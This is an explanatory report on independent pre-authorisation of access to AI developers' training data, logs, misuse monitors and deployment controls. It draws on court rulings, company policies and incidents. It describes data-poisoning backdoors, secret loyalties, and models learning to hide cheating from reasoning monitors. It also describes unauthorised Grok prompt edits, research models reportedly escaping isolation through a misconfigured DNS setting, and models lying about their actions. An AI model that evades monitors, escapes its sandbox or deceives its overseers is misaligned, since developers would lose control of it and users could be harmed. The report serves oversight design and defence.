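# Independent Pre-Authorisation of Access to AI Training Data, Logs and Deployment Controls

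## What pre-authorisation is and why it depends on the applicant

Pre-authorisation means that someone other than the applicant decides in advance whether to allow access. Police usually need such a decision to search a house, and scientists often need one to use patient records. At an AI developer, pre-authorisation can cover the data a model learns from, the records of what people type to it, the systems that monitor for misuse, and the settings that control the deployed model. Hardly anyone has measured how well such checks work inside AI companies. Most of the evidence comes from surveillance warrants, research-data committees and computer security, and not all of it applies to AI companies.

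### One request, from application to audit

Suppose a company runs a misuse detector, a program that scans users' chatbot conversations and flags any that look like misuse, such as fraud or an attempt to write malware. The detector has started missing cases, and an engineer asks to read 50,000 stored conversations to find out why and fix it.

The engineer is the applicant, a term that covers any person, organisation or AI agent asking for access. The conversations are part of the company's logs, which also record the model's actions and what staff did to the company's systems. The detector is part of the company's monitoring, meaning the people and programs that watch models and staff for misuse or unsafe behaviour.

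Both the number and the purpose are plausible. Some attacks show up only across many messages. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a help article on rules that took effect in June 2026, gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into free Claude.ai*, an older help page, allowed the company to use flagged conversations to train classifiers for this kind of detection.

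The request goes to an approver, the person or body that grants, limits or refuses it. The approver might agree to fewer conversations, with the names removed, for a fixed period. The company can enforce that decision in its systems through multi-party authorisation, a technical rule that blocks an action until a second person has approved it. The system records each conversation the engineer opens, and an auditor later compares the record with the permission. If the detector had failed in the middle of an attack, the engineer might have used emergency access instead, reading the conversations first and having the access reviewed afterwards.

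The approver has heard only one side. The users don't know about the request, and nobody is there to argue that the engineer could repair the detector another way. Lawyers call this an "ex parte", or one-sided, application. The approver learns about the fault, the alternatives and the engineer's plans mostly from the engineer, so even a fully independent approver with good judgment can approve the wrong thing.

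Companies already restrict this kind of reading. By default, Anthropic's employees cannot access conversations on consumer accounts, except those that a user agrees to share with feedback or that designated Trust & Safety staff need to see to enforce the usage policy. According to the June 2026 article, Anthropic had also begun to keep conversations for 30 days from business customers who previously had nothing stored. Only a small set of approved reviewers could read them, through a controlled path, and a tamper-proof log recorded every access. Anthropic dropped the retention requirement less than three months later, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Rules like these set in advance who may look and when. Pre-authorisation also requires someone outside the requesting team to decide on each request.

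### Reading and changing

Reading and changing do different kinds of damage, and the damage depends on what the applicant gets into.

| | What reading can give away | What changing can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data**: the material from which a model learns, including fine-tuning examples (used to adjust an already trained model) and reward signals (scores that training pushes the model to raise) | Personal or confidential material; what the developer taught the model to refuse | Alter the behaviour of every model trained on it, perhaps in ways that tests miss |
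| **Logs** | Users' private conversations; the activity of staff | Erase or forge the evidence of what happened |
| **Monitoring** | What the detectors look for, and so how to avoid them | Hide a whole category of misuse, or bury it in false alarms |
| **Deployment controls**: the settings that govern a model in use, such as system prompts (standing instructions to the model), safety filters, user permissions and the power to shut it down | The model's instructions and the gaps in its filters | Remove a safeguard for every user at once, or stop the service |

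Even read-only access to monitoring systems is often a significant risk, because someone who knows the threshold at which a detector fires can more easily stay below it.

The engineer will read logs, turn some of the conversations into training data for the detector, and then put the changed detector into the company's monitoring. This request also looks read-only, but an approver who signs off "read access to logs" has considered only the first step. If the new detector misses some kind of fraud, the harm will have come from a change that nobody outside the team examined.

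### Who asks

Company staff are the most obvious applicants, and internal policy binds them. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) counts improper system access, bypassing access controls and mishandling restricted data as misconduct. Public authorities have legal powers but may need a court's permission to use them, depending on the country and the data. Outside researchers and litigants have neither an employment contract with the developer nor police powers. Litigants usually face an opponent who can object, so their requests are less one-sided than a company engineer's.

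AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with permissions of their own, are the newest applicants. An agent may well have filed the request for the 50,000 conversations. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, reports that agents built by military personnel on the GenAI.mil platform are authorised to work with the US Department of War's most sensitive unclassified data. Most of the rules on insider risk still refer to "a person". The memo also collects research in which models lied about their own actions or covertly tried to reach restricted tools, though Pistillo and colleagues caution that behaviour in adversarial tests need not recur in deployment. Still, an approver has to rely on the applicant's word, and what makes human applicants careful with the truth, such as the fear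 of dismissal, has no obvious effect on an agent.

### Checking before and checking afterwards

It would be quicker to let the engineer in, record everything and audit it later, and for much routine work that may be enough.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-746/18 H. K. v Prokuratuur* (2021) concerned phone records that investigators had obtained with a public prosecutor's approval. An Estonian court had relied partly on those records when it sentenced a defendant to two years in prison for theft and other offences. The EU court held that a court or an independent body must review a reasoned request before investigators can access such records, and that a prosecutor who directs the investigation cannot carry out that review. It also held that a later review by a court cannot make up for the lack of a prior one, because it cannot prevent access that goes beyond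 what is strictly necessary. The court made an exception for justified urgency, in which case the review must follow within a short time.

The ruling is about fundamental rights and does not measure which check catches more. It concerns state access to phone data and does not require AI companies to have their engineers' requests approved, but its reasoning also applies to AI, if anything more strongly. An auditor who discovers in March that the engineer copied the conversations in January can have the engineer disciplined, but can't make anyone forget what they read or be sure of finding every copy. Changes made through training are also hard to reverse, because a model keeps at least some of what it learned from a file after someone deletes the file. The developer can return to an earlier saved version if it kept one and noticed the problem in time, but by then the altered model may have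 answered millions of users, or outsiders may have downloaded it.

The early check also has a weakness, which the same judgment shows. An approver decides before anyone has consulted the data, so the Court of Justice of the European Union had to base the assessment on the risk that a category of data generally carries, whatever the particular records contain. The approver of the engineer's request also has to decide without knowing what the records contain. Some of the 50,000 conversations may concern a user's illness or a company's unreleased product, and nobody can say how many. An auditor knows far more afterwards, including which conversations the engineer opened, what searches the engineer ran and whether the detector improved.

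Prior approval delays every request, including harmless ones, and the detector goes on missing misuse while the engineer waits. It also takes up the time of approvers, who may start to approve requests without checking them properly. An audit delays nobody and can work from a sample. But it depends on someone reading the logs, which must be complete and impossible for the applicant to alter, so audit alone is poorly suited to requests for access to change the logs. An audit also depends on how long the data are kept. Under Anthropic's June 2026 rules, the company would delete most of the retained conversations after 30 days. An auditor who arrived in week six might find an entry showing that a reviewer opened a conversation, but be unable to judge the reviewer's reason because the conversation had been deleted. Keeping everything longer would help the auditor but leave more private text in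 storage.

An audit can also deter, since people behave better when they expect someone to look. That works on applicants who care about getting caught.

### The duty of candour

Courts have long had to decide applications where only one side is heard. Their main remedy is a duty of candour, which requires the applicant to disclose every relevant fact, including those against the request. Under the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal*, a US state rule for lawyers, an advocate may ordinarily present one side and leave the other to the opponent. When there is no opponent, the lawyer must tell the judge all the material facts the lawyer knows, adverse or not, that the judge needs for an informed decision.

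The Investigatory Powers Tribunal gave a fuller recent statement of the duty in *Beth v Security Service* (2025). The tribunal is the British court that hears complaints about covert surveillance and the intelligence services, and it had just learned that MI5, the domestic security service, had given it false evidence. Drawing on a 2018 Court of Appeal judgment, it described the duty as "self-policing", meaning that the public authority itself has to bring forward the relevant matters, "the good, the bad and the ugly". The authority's written evidence must not obscure a central matter, even by accident. An authority can also mislead by omission, either by leaving out a material fact or document or by failing to identify its significance. The tribunal added that these principles apply with even greater force to its own work, because claimants and their lawyers never see the secret material,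 so they cannot challenge it.

An applicant can easily fail to identify the significance of a fact without lying. The engineer might attach the whole incident record to the request without pointing out the awkward entry on page 70. Blake Morgan's *recent cases considering worldwide freezing orders*, a law firm's note, reports that in a 2019 dispute over frozen assets, the English High Court said disclosure has to be fair and even-handed, and that merely exhibiting numerous documents is not enough.

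The versions of the duty differ on how much the applicant has to find out. The tribunal's summary and the Nebraska rule both refer to facts the applicant or lawyer knows. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a wider duty for English injunctions, which also covers facts that proper enquiries would have revealed and requires the applicant to correct mistakes as they come to light. The wider duty suits the engineer's case better, because under the narrower one an engineer who never asked whether there was a gentler way to repair the detector would have nothing to disclose.

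It is less certain how much of this applies inside a company. The tribunal's version rests partly on the idea that a public authority shares the court's interest in upholding the law and is not defending a private interest. An engineer with a deadline is not in that position, but neither is a business asking a court to freeze a rival's assets, and English law still requires candour from the business. The larger difference is in how the duty is enforced. A court can set aside an order it made on incomplete facts, and a professional regulator can discipline the lawyers. An engineer owes an internal approver only what the contract and company policy require. A ban on bypassing access controls does not by itself oblige anyone to volunteer facts that weaken their own request, so a company that wants candour has to require it in its rules.

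### When an omission is material

Mr Justice Chamberlain explained what an applicant must disclose in a 2020 High Court case about a drugs search in Merseyside. The applicant should put on a "defence hat" and tell the judge what the absent person would say. Nobody can disclose everything, so the courts do not undo a decision for every omission. They ask whether the omission was material, meaning that the information the magistrate should have had might reasonably have led to a refusal.

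The police in that case had relied on 14 intelligence reports. One described an earlier search of the same house which had turned up "a large quantity of cash" along with cannabis. The police left out that the occupant had said the cash, £2,130, came from a loan, the sale of a vehicle and savings, though they did not believe him. They also left out that there was too little cannabis to justify a forensic test, and that officers had seen nothing untoward on three later visits about unrelated matters. Chamberlain found that the police had breached their duty, but he dismissed the claim because at least nine of the reports were newer than all of those events and, on the evidence as a whole, no reasonable magistrate could have refused.

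Under the "might reasonably have" wording, a court need not find that the magistrate *would* have refused the warrant. Lord Justice Elias had earlier rejected that stricter test, partly because it would leave applicants better off for having kept quiet, and partly because a court often cannot tell what a fully informed magistrate would have done. Even the "might" test lets a careless applicant with a strong case keep the warrant. Chamberlain left open whether a deliberate attempt to mislead should undo a warrant even when the omission was not material. The court learned of the gaps only because the occupant knew about the search and sued, whereas a user whose conversation the engineer reads will probably never find out.

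Suppose the engineer leaves out that the company already has a tool for studying conversations without opening them. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* describes one that reports general patterns and gives employees no access to the raw text. CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* reports that OpenAI's planned system would send its staff a signal about the type of misuse without letting them read the conversations. The omission is material because an approver who knew about the tool could reasonably have asked the engineer to try it first, or allowed access to 500 conversations instead of 50,000. The engineer may think the tool is too coarse to show why a detector fails, and may well be right. Chamberlain's advice to police still applies, which is to disclose both the point against the request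 and the answer to it, and let the person deciding judge whether the answer is good.

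## Deciding which access needs approval

The law largely leaves developers to decide which kinds of access need approval. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in California, New York and the European Union. The two American laws require developers of the most advanced models to describe their plans for managing catastrophic risks from internal use of those models, but set no minimum standard for the plans. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to protect against insider threats, including sabotage by models. These rules are too general to determine whether an engineer needs permission to read 50,000 stored conversations.

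### Three questions for each item

A useful item on the list names an action and the data or control it applies to, such as "read stored conversations with names attached" or "change the misuse detector's threshold". "Logs" is too broad, because it covers both a chart of daily traffic and the full text of someone's conversation about a divorce. For each item, the developer can ask what one person could do with that access alone, whether anyone could undo it, and who would notice.

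The first question is about the worst plausible holder of the access, who might be a dishonest employee, an outsider with a stolen password or a misbehaving AI agent. Asking it also reveals items that people forget. Delaney and colleagues list what a rogue employee or model could corrupt inside a developer: artificially generated training data, the simulated tasks that models practise on, safety tests, the training code, and the AI graders that score a model's answers during training. Someone who can edit a grader can change what a model learns without editing any training documents.

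Some changes take much longer to undo than others. An engineer can restore an old system prompt in minutes, but retraining a model on clean data may take weeks.

The third question is the one where it is easiest to underestimate the risk. For example, one person can make the misuse detector less sensitive, and this can do lasting harm even though a colleague can reverse it in a minute. The detector produces fewer alerts because it misses fraud, but to the people monitoring it, there seems to be less fraud. Restoring the setting doesn't undo the fraud that was missed, so the developer has to ask how long the change could last before anyone reversed it.

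### System prompts and the Grok incidents

An incident at xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, shows what one person can do with a system prompt. In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal its instructions and found a line telling it to ignore sources that said Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's owner, spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said publicly that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help. The company reversed it after people pointed it out.

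The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok's account on the social network X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. According to xAI's statement the next day, someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this change bypassed it.

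xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to set up a team that would watch around the clock for problems its automated systems missed. Only the promise of added checks concerns prior approval. The other two make it likelier that somebody notices. That was already the least bad part of both incidents, because Grok's replies were public and users spotted the problem themselves. A prompt that made a model slightly kinder to one company's products might have lasted for months.

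Applying the three questions to a system prompt shows that one person can change it for every user at once, that it can be restored quickly, and that outsiders may or may not notice the change. This is a reason to require a second person's approval for every change, and something stricter when the subject is political or the change would be hard to spot. The May incident also shows that listing an item achieves little if the software still lets people change it without approval, a problem addressed in "Enforcing the decision and dealing with false statements".

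The wording of each item that needs approval matters too. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, which xAI traced to an update to code upstream of the bot. The update was live for 16 hours and left Grok prone to echo extremist posts by X users. A rule that covered only the file containing the system prompt could have missed such a change. It would be safer, though clumsier, to cover "anything that alters the text the model receives before it answers".

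### Training data

Training data needs stricter protection than a system prompt, which stops affecting the model once someone removes it. The effects of training data stay in the model, and often nothing visible connects them to their source.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the best-known experiment on this in October 2025. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), on data that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to make the models produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. Hidden behaviour of this kind, which appears only with its trigger, is called a backdoor. One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but about 250 did at every model size,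 even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

The 250 poisoned documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, which contained about 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, that is about 260 million documents, and an inspector who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

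Producing gibberish on cue is little more than a nuisance. The researchers did not know whether the number would stay so low for larger models or more complicated behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a separate study of 24 models in which the larger ones picked up harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than the smaller ones did. They also describe a real case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek used the text in training its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety rules.

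Pre-authorisation would not have stopped Pliny, who had no access to DeepSeek's systems. It does nothing about text that a developer collects from the open internet, which needs filters and records of where each document came from. It can control whether insiders add a new source, change the filters, or edit the much smaller sets of examples that developers use for fine-tuning. It can also control who reads the filters. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence officers who steal engineers' passwords and, as their first step inside the company, use read access alone to work out what its filters let through. The officers then flood public code sites with material that will pass those filters.

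The risk of what Banerjee and Aarne call a secret loyalty justifies the strictest approval. A model with a secret loyalty would work for one person or group all the time, across many kinds of task, while appearing to serve its users, whereas a backdoored model misbehaves only when triggered. There is no known case so far. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models lacked the awareness and independence for this when they wrote, but might soon have them.

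It still affects the list because a senior figure at the developer might want such a model, as might a foreign government. A colleague who reports to that senior figure would find it hard to refuse a request. Approval from a second person is enough for most items, but for changes to what a flagship model learns, that person should be someone the applicant can't promote or dismiss.

### Reward signals

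A training change can cause harm by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers run monitors that read this text for signs of cheating, such as a plan to pass a test by tampering with it. If a developer penalises cheating during training, and a settings error applies the penalty to the written reasoning as well, the model could learn to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would then miss the cheating.

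The slip could go unnoticed because it would make one of the company's own safety measurements look misleadingly good. Anyone who tracked only the shortcuts that the model discussed openly would see an improvement. That is a good reason to list changes to reward signals as needing approval, even where everyone trusts the staff.

However, approval might not catch such a slip. Penalising shortcuts sounds sensible, so an approver who read only the stated purpose would probably agree. The mistake is in where the penalty applies. To find it, the approver would need to see the exact change to the settings, or the results of a short trial run that also counted the shortcuts the model did not mention. So the list should specify the evidence each kind of request must include.

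Connecting a monitor to the training process should be a separate item on the list of access that needs approval. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Google's safety report on the model, which says Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, so that the model's reasoning stays useful for monitoring. Making such a connection looks like an ordinary engineering task, and the work may be split between teams. An engineer who repairs a misuse detector could break a rule like Google's without meaning to, if another team later used the detector's flags to penalise the chatbot's reasoning.

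### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they do

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for two-party control over all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying the most advanced models. Nobody would have standing access to the critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for it, for a limited time, and give a business reason. Anthropic wrote that large technology companies already worked this way, that new AI companies without their resources could too, and that it was putting the controls in place itself.

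The proposal covers nearly everything in this section, but it accepts approval from a coworker, who is not independent, and a business reason that can be one line long. It protects well against a stolen password or a lone employee acting on impulse, but would do less to stop a team whose members face the same deadline and overlook the same risks.

Anthropic's later and more specific commitments concentrate on theft. In May 2025, the company introduced a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, which it said included two-party authorisation for access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy from the same month did not require the security standard to withstand state-backed programmes that target the company or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request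 more access. There is a case for excluding insiders, since stopping a determined and trusted employee is extremely hard and a promise to do so might be false, but people who can request more access are the applicants whom pre-authorisation is supposed to check.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Delaney and colleagues point out that version 3.0, from February 2026, includes sabotage from within by an AI system among the threats it covers. This makes the policy more relevant to this section, because a saboteur would want to alter training data or monitoring and might have no use for a copy of the weights.

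OpenAI's published rules instead require approval for a model to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test a model in sealed-off environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment, it is released to the public. A model needs a safety review to advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership accepts or rejects them. That version is being replaced. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its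 safety rules and tightening permissions across its research systems, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal test.

Even a small gap in isolation can matter. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on 20 September another model, a research model in training, used a misconfigured DNS setting to get round its isolation and gain limited access to the internet. DNS is the system that turns web names into network addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Few people listing dangerous permissions would think of DNS settings, but they might have included them if they had asked what one person or model could do with a faulty setting.

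Stage reviews can delay a release. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But these reviews serve a different purpose from pre-authorisation. A review in October establishes that a model was acceptable with the prompt, filters and permissions it had then. If an engineer changes the filters in November, the review no longer describes what users get. A developer can close that gap by listing the changes that require another review.

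The model's permissions should also be monitored between reviews. According to IT之家, OpenAI's employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. An employee who connects an agent to Slack gives it access to thousands of private messages, perhaps with a single click.

### A list in three tiers

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers restrict the use of their most advanced internal models in tiers, according to who needs them and possibly who has security clearance. The same approach works for data and controls. The table below illustrates how a developer might apply the three questions, and its numbers are arbitrary starting points.

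| | No approval, but the system keeps a record | A colleague's approval | Independent approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | Read public datasets; train small experimental models that nobody will use | Add documents from an approved source; repair formatting | Add a new source; read or change the filters; change fine-tuning examples or reward signals for a model that staff or the public will use |
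| **Logs** | Read totals and trends | Read up to 100 conversations, with names removed, within a week | Read more than 100, or any with names attached; alter or delete any log |
| **Monitoring** | See whether the detectors are running | Test a new detector beside the live one, without letting it block anything | Change or switch off a live detector; read its thresholds; use a monitor's output in training |
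| **Deployment controls** | Stop a model; restore the last approved settings | Correct routine wording in a live system prompt | Change what a prompt says about a named person or a political subject; weaken a safety filter; give an AI agent standing permissions |

Both unauthorised Grok prompts of 2025 would have fallen in the right-hand column. So would the engineer's request for 50,000 conversations, but other parts of the project fall in other cells. Looking at overall trends needs no approval. A colleague could approve a first sample of 100 conversations, and later a test of the repaired detector beside the old one. An independent approver would have to decide whether the engineer can read the other 49,900 conversations and switch on the repaired detector. Putting the whole plan in one request would be sensible, so that the approver can see what the reading is meant to lead to.

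People may split their requests to stay under any numerical limit. An engineer could make 500 requests for 100 conversations each, perhaps through several colleagues, so the system has to add up what has been read for each project and escalate any request that takes the total past the limit.

Stopping a model is in the left-hand column because delay is dangerous. According to IT之家, OpenAI's new central control can halt a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order, and finding a second person to approve the order would often take longer. A needless shutdown can also harm people who depend on the service, so someone should review every shutdown afterwards. Restoring old settings is safe only if they are the last approved version. Otherwise, someone could restore a two-year-old prompt with a known weakness.

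A developer can publish the tiers, but probably not every detail. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies use a confidential annex to tell regulators how many people have each level of access, because a full account of the defences against insiders would help an insider get past them.

### The cost of a long list

Independent approval should be required for only a small share of requests, so that approvers have time to review each one. Managers may want to require it for every kind of access, because any of them could lead to harm and no manager wants to be blamed for leaving one out. But suppose that 1,000 employees each make four requests a week and an approver spends ten minutes on each. Reviewing them all would take 667 hours a week, enough work for about 17 full-time approvers. The company would probably hire only three, who would have less than two minutes for each request and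 would soon be approving most of them unread. If only one request in 50 needed independent approval, there would be 80 a week, and a single approver could spend half an hour on each. "Writing and deciding a request" covers the evidence that overloaded approvers approve requests without reading them.

Delays in approval also cause harm. OpenAI says that its stage reviews slow its releases, which may be acceptable for a new model but not for the repair of a broken detector. The staff who most need to read logs and adjust monitors are often the safety staff, so a long list of access that needs approval can slow safety work more than the product work it was meant to restrain. People who wait too long also get around the process by borrowing a colleague's access or calling every request an emergency.

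Anthropic's 2023 proposal is a counterexample, since it covered every system involved in building and running a model, and the company still thought that even small developers could manage it. Anthropic admitted that security can interfere with productivity but believed that companies could limit the effect. That is plausible for a quick check by a coworker who already understands the work. An independent approver has to learn the background of each request before judging it, so covering the same systems takes far more time. The middle column can therefore include many kinds of access, provided that few are in the right-hand column.

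AI agents will make access approval harder to manage, because an agent can file more requests in an hour than an engineer does in a year. Delaney and colleagues warn that automated research may move too fast for humans to oversee. A developer could let agents work freely inside sealed-off copies of the data and require approval only when something leaves the copy or changes a live system. This would reduce the number of requests without exempting agents from the list of access that needs approval.

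The first version of any list will contain some mistakes. The developer can use the records from the left-hand column to identify unapproved actions that later caused trouble, and move those to the right-hand column. Moving an item to the left should need independent approval, because otherwise someone who wanted to change a reward signal without asking could first move reward signals to the left-hand column.

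## Requests from police, regulators, litigants and researchers

A developer's access restrictions bind its own staff, but not a detective with a warrant or a newspaper with a court order. Outsiders get access to logs, training data and models by separate routes, most of which require someone other than the applicant to agree first. Regulators are the main exception. Outside evaluators, by contrast, need permission from the company they want to examine. Users rarely get a say before their conversations leave the company.

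### Police warrants in the United States

In October 2025 Thomas Brewster reported in Forbes on the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, wanted to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. The administrator had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and answers. The agent quoted these in a warrant application, requesting the name, address, payment details and other conversations of whoever had entered the prompts. According to *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet, and the government arrested a suspect.

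The judge heard only the government, which had to show probable cause, meaning good reason to think that the account held evidence of a crime. OpenAI could have challenged the warrant once it arrived, but the suspect could not, because the warrant was under seal. Pfefferkorn, who writes about surveillance law at Stanford, thought this request was properly limited. An account matched only if its user had entered one specific prompt and received two long, specific answers, so there was little risk of exposing the wrong person.

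The next warrant may be a reverse warrant, which requires a company to identify everyone whose data matches given criteria, such as everyone who searched for a street address before a fire there. The results could include the arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza courier. After Google started complying with reverse warrants for location data, they grew to over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer answer them. If OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably find many accounts the same way.

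In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided by the US Supreme Court on 29 June 2026, police investigating a credit union robbery had used a "geofence" warrant, which asks for records of the phones that were in a given area. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains that the court held that police carry out a search when they get such records from a company, so the constitution's limits on searches apply. The court sent the question of whether this warrant was reasonable back to the appeals court. The case was not about chatbots. A conversation about an illness seems at least as private as a record of where a phone has been, but before the ruling Pfefferkorn predicted years of litigation over how it would apply to AI.

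The Stored Communications Act also limits what communications companies may give the government. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and answers are the "contents" of communications under the Act, so police need a warrant to get them. The agent in the ChatGPT case relied on the Act, which suggests that the government agrees, although Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have reused a template written for email.

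Company policy adds some protection while the law is unsettled. Under OpenAI's (2026) rules, in effect since 1 January, US authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to obtain conversations. A subpoena, a formal demand that usually requires no judge's approval, can be enough for account details. A request must also unambiguously identify the accounts it concerns, and OpenAI could cite this rule to refuse a reverse warrant covering thousands of people. The company tells users before it discloses their data unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional, and it sends a delayed notice once a legal ban on notice expires. xAI has a vaguer policy of requesting "appropriate legal process", with a subpoena given as one example.

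The number of requests is growing quickly from a low base. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for content, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. The total, 794, is about 11 times the 71 reported for the second half of 2024. That is still small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, though a single request can cover several accounts and years of conversation. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received two content requests, covering eight accounts, and provided data in response to both. It also received 20 requests for other data and provided some in seven cases. The figures don't show whether it refused the other 13 or had nothing to give. Both companies report secret national security demands separately, in broad ranges.

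In an emergency, a company may disclose data without a judge's approval (see "Enforcing the decision and dealing with false statements"). It may also go to the police unprompted, in which case nobody has applied for the data and nobody outside the company approves the disclosure. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points out that companies decide largely in private which alarming conversations to refer, and that outsiders know almost nothing about their criteria or error rates.

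### Production orders in the European Union

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation lets an authority in one member state send a demand for data directly to a provider's representative in another. It has applied everywhere in the EU except Denmark since 18 August 2026, according to *E-Evidence Regulation*, a guide by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Before then, a French investigator who wanted data from OpenAI's Irish company would normally have gone through the Irish authorities.

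*The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) sets out who must approve each kind of order. A judge, a court or an investigating judge must issue or validate an order for the content of communications or for most traffic data, such as who contacted whom and when. A public prosecutor can approve an order for a subscriber's name or for data used only to identify someone. European courts have often had to decide whether a prosecutor is independent enough to do this (see "Choosing an independent approver"). The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the investigator must be able to get a similar order in their own country. If the order is for content, the offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison or be on a short list, made up mainly of attacks on information systems.

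The developer can object that a certificate is incomplete or plainly wrong, that the developer does not hold the data, or that compliance would break another country's law. However, it does not see the case against its user. The certificate names the data and the deadline, and the developer usually does not receive the order behind it. Salgado and colleagues note that a provider may therefore be unable to spot legal or factual defects. With so little information, ten days to respond and a possible penalty of up to 2% of worldwide turnover for failing to comply, the developer has little reason to contest a certificate to protect a user's privacy.

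A second public authority partly makes up for this. For many orders seeking content or traffic data, the authorities in the provider's country are notified at the same time as the provider and have ten days to refuse. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*, lists possible grounds including a manifest breach of fundamental rights, legal privilege, press freedom, and conduct that is not a crime in the provider's country. In an emergency, the provider must hand over the data within eight hours, while the second authority has 96 hours to object. By then the investigators may have read everything, and an objection can only restrict what they do with it.

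The investigating authority must inform the person concerned, but it can wait if telling them would endanger the investigation. The person can then challenge the order in a court of the country that issued it.

It is unclear whether the Regulation covers chatbots. It applies to services that let users communicate with one another and to services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. ChatGPT users don't talk to other users, but the service stores their conversations so that they can return to them. That storage may be enough to bring ChatGPT under the Regulation, but no EU court has settled the point.

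The national laws the system needs are also incomplete. A week before the start date, Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence day one is approaching* counted 11 member states with implementing laws and ten with no public progress. Ireland was among the 11, so an order to a representative there can take effect if the issuing country has also finished its legislation.

### Regulators under the EU AI Act

A judge must approve an American warrant or a European order for content before investigators can obtain conversations. The EU's AI Act does not require regulators to get a judge's approval. The authority that wants access decides for itself whether the legal conditions are met, and the developer can go to court afterwards.

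Article 74 concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Once all the Act's duties for these systems have taken effect, national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, will be able to demand full access to a system's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it, as far as they need it for their work. The developer may have to provide remote access.

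The conditions for access to source code are stricter. The authority must give reasons, it must need the code to judge whether the system complies with the Act, and it must already have found that tests and documents were not enough. An approver inside a company could reasonably apply the same conditions to a request from the engineer with the broken misuse detector. Under the Act, though, the authority itself decides whether its request meets them.

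Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act give the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, which seems broad enough to include some logs. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the documents were insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

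A request under either article must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states, before starting an evaluation. The Board cannot veto the evaluation, so consulting it is a weaker check than independent prior approval. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. Article 92 leaves the detailed arrangements, including how to choose the experts, to implementing rules that the Commission itself adopts.

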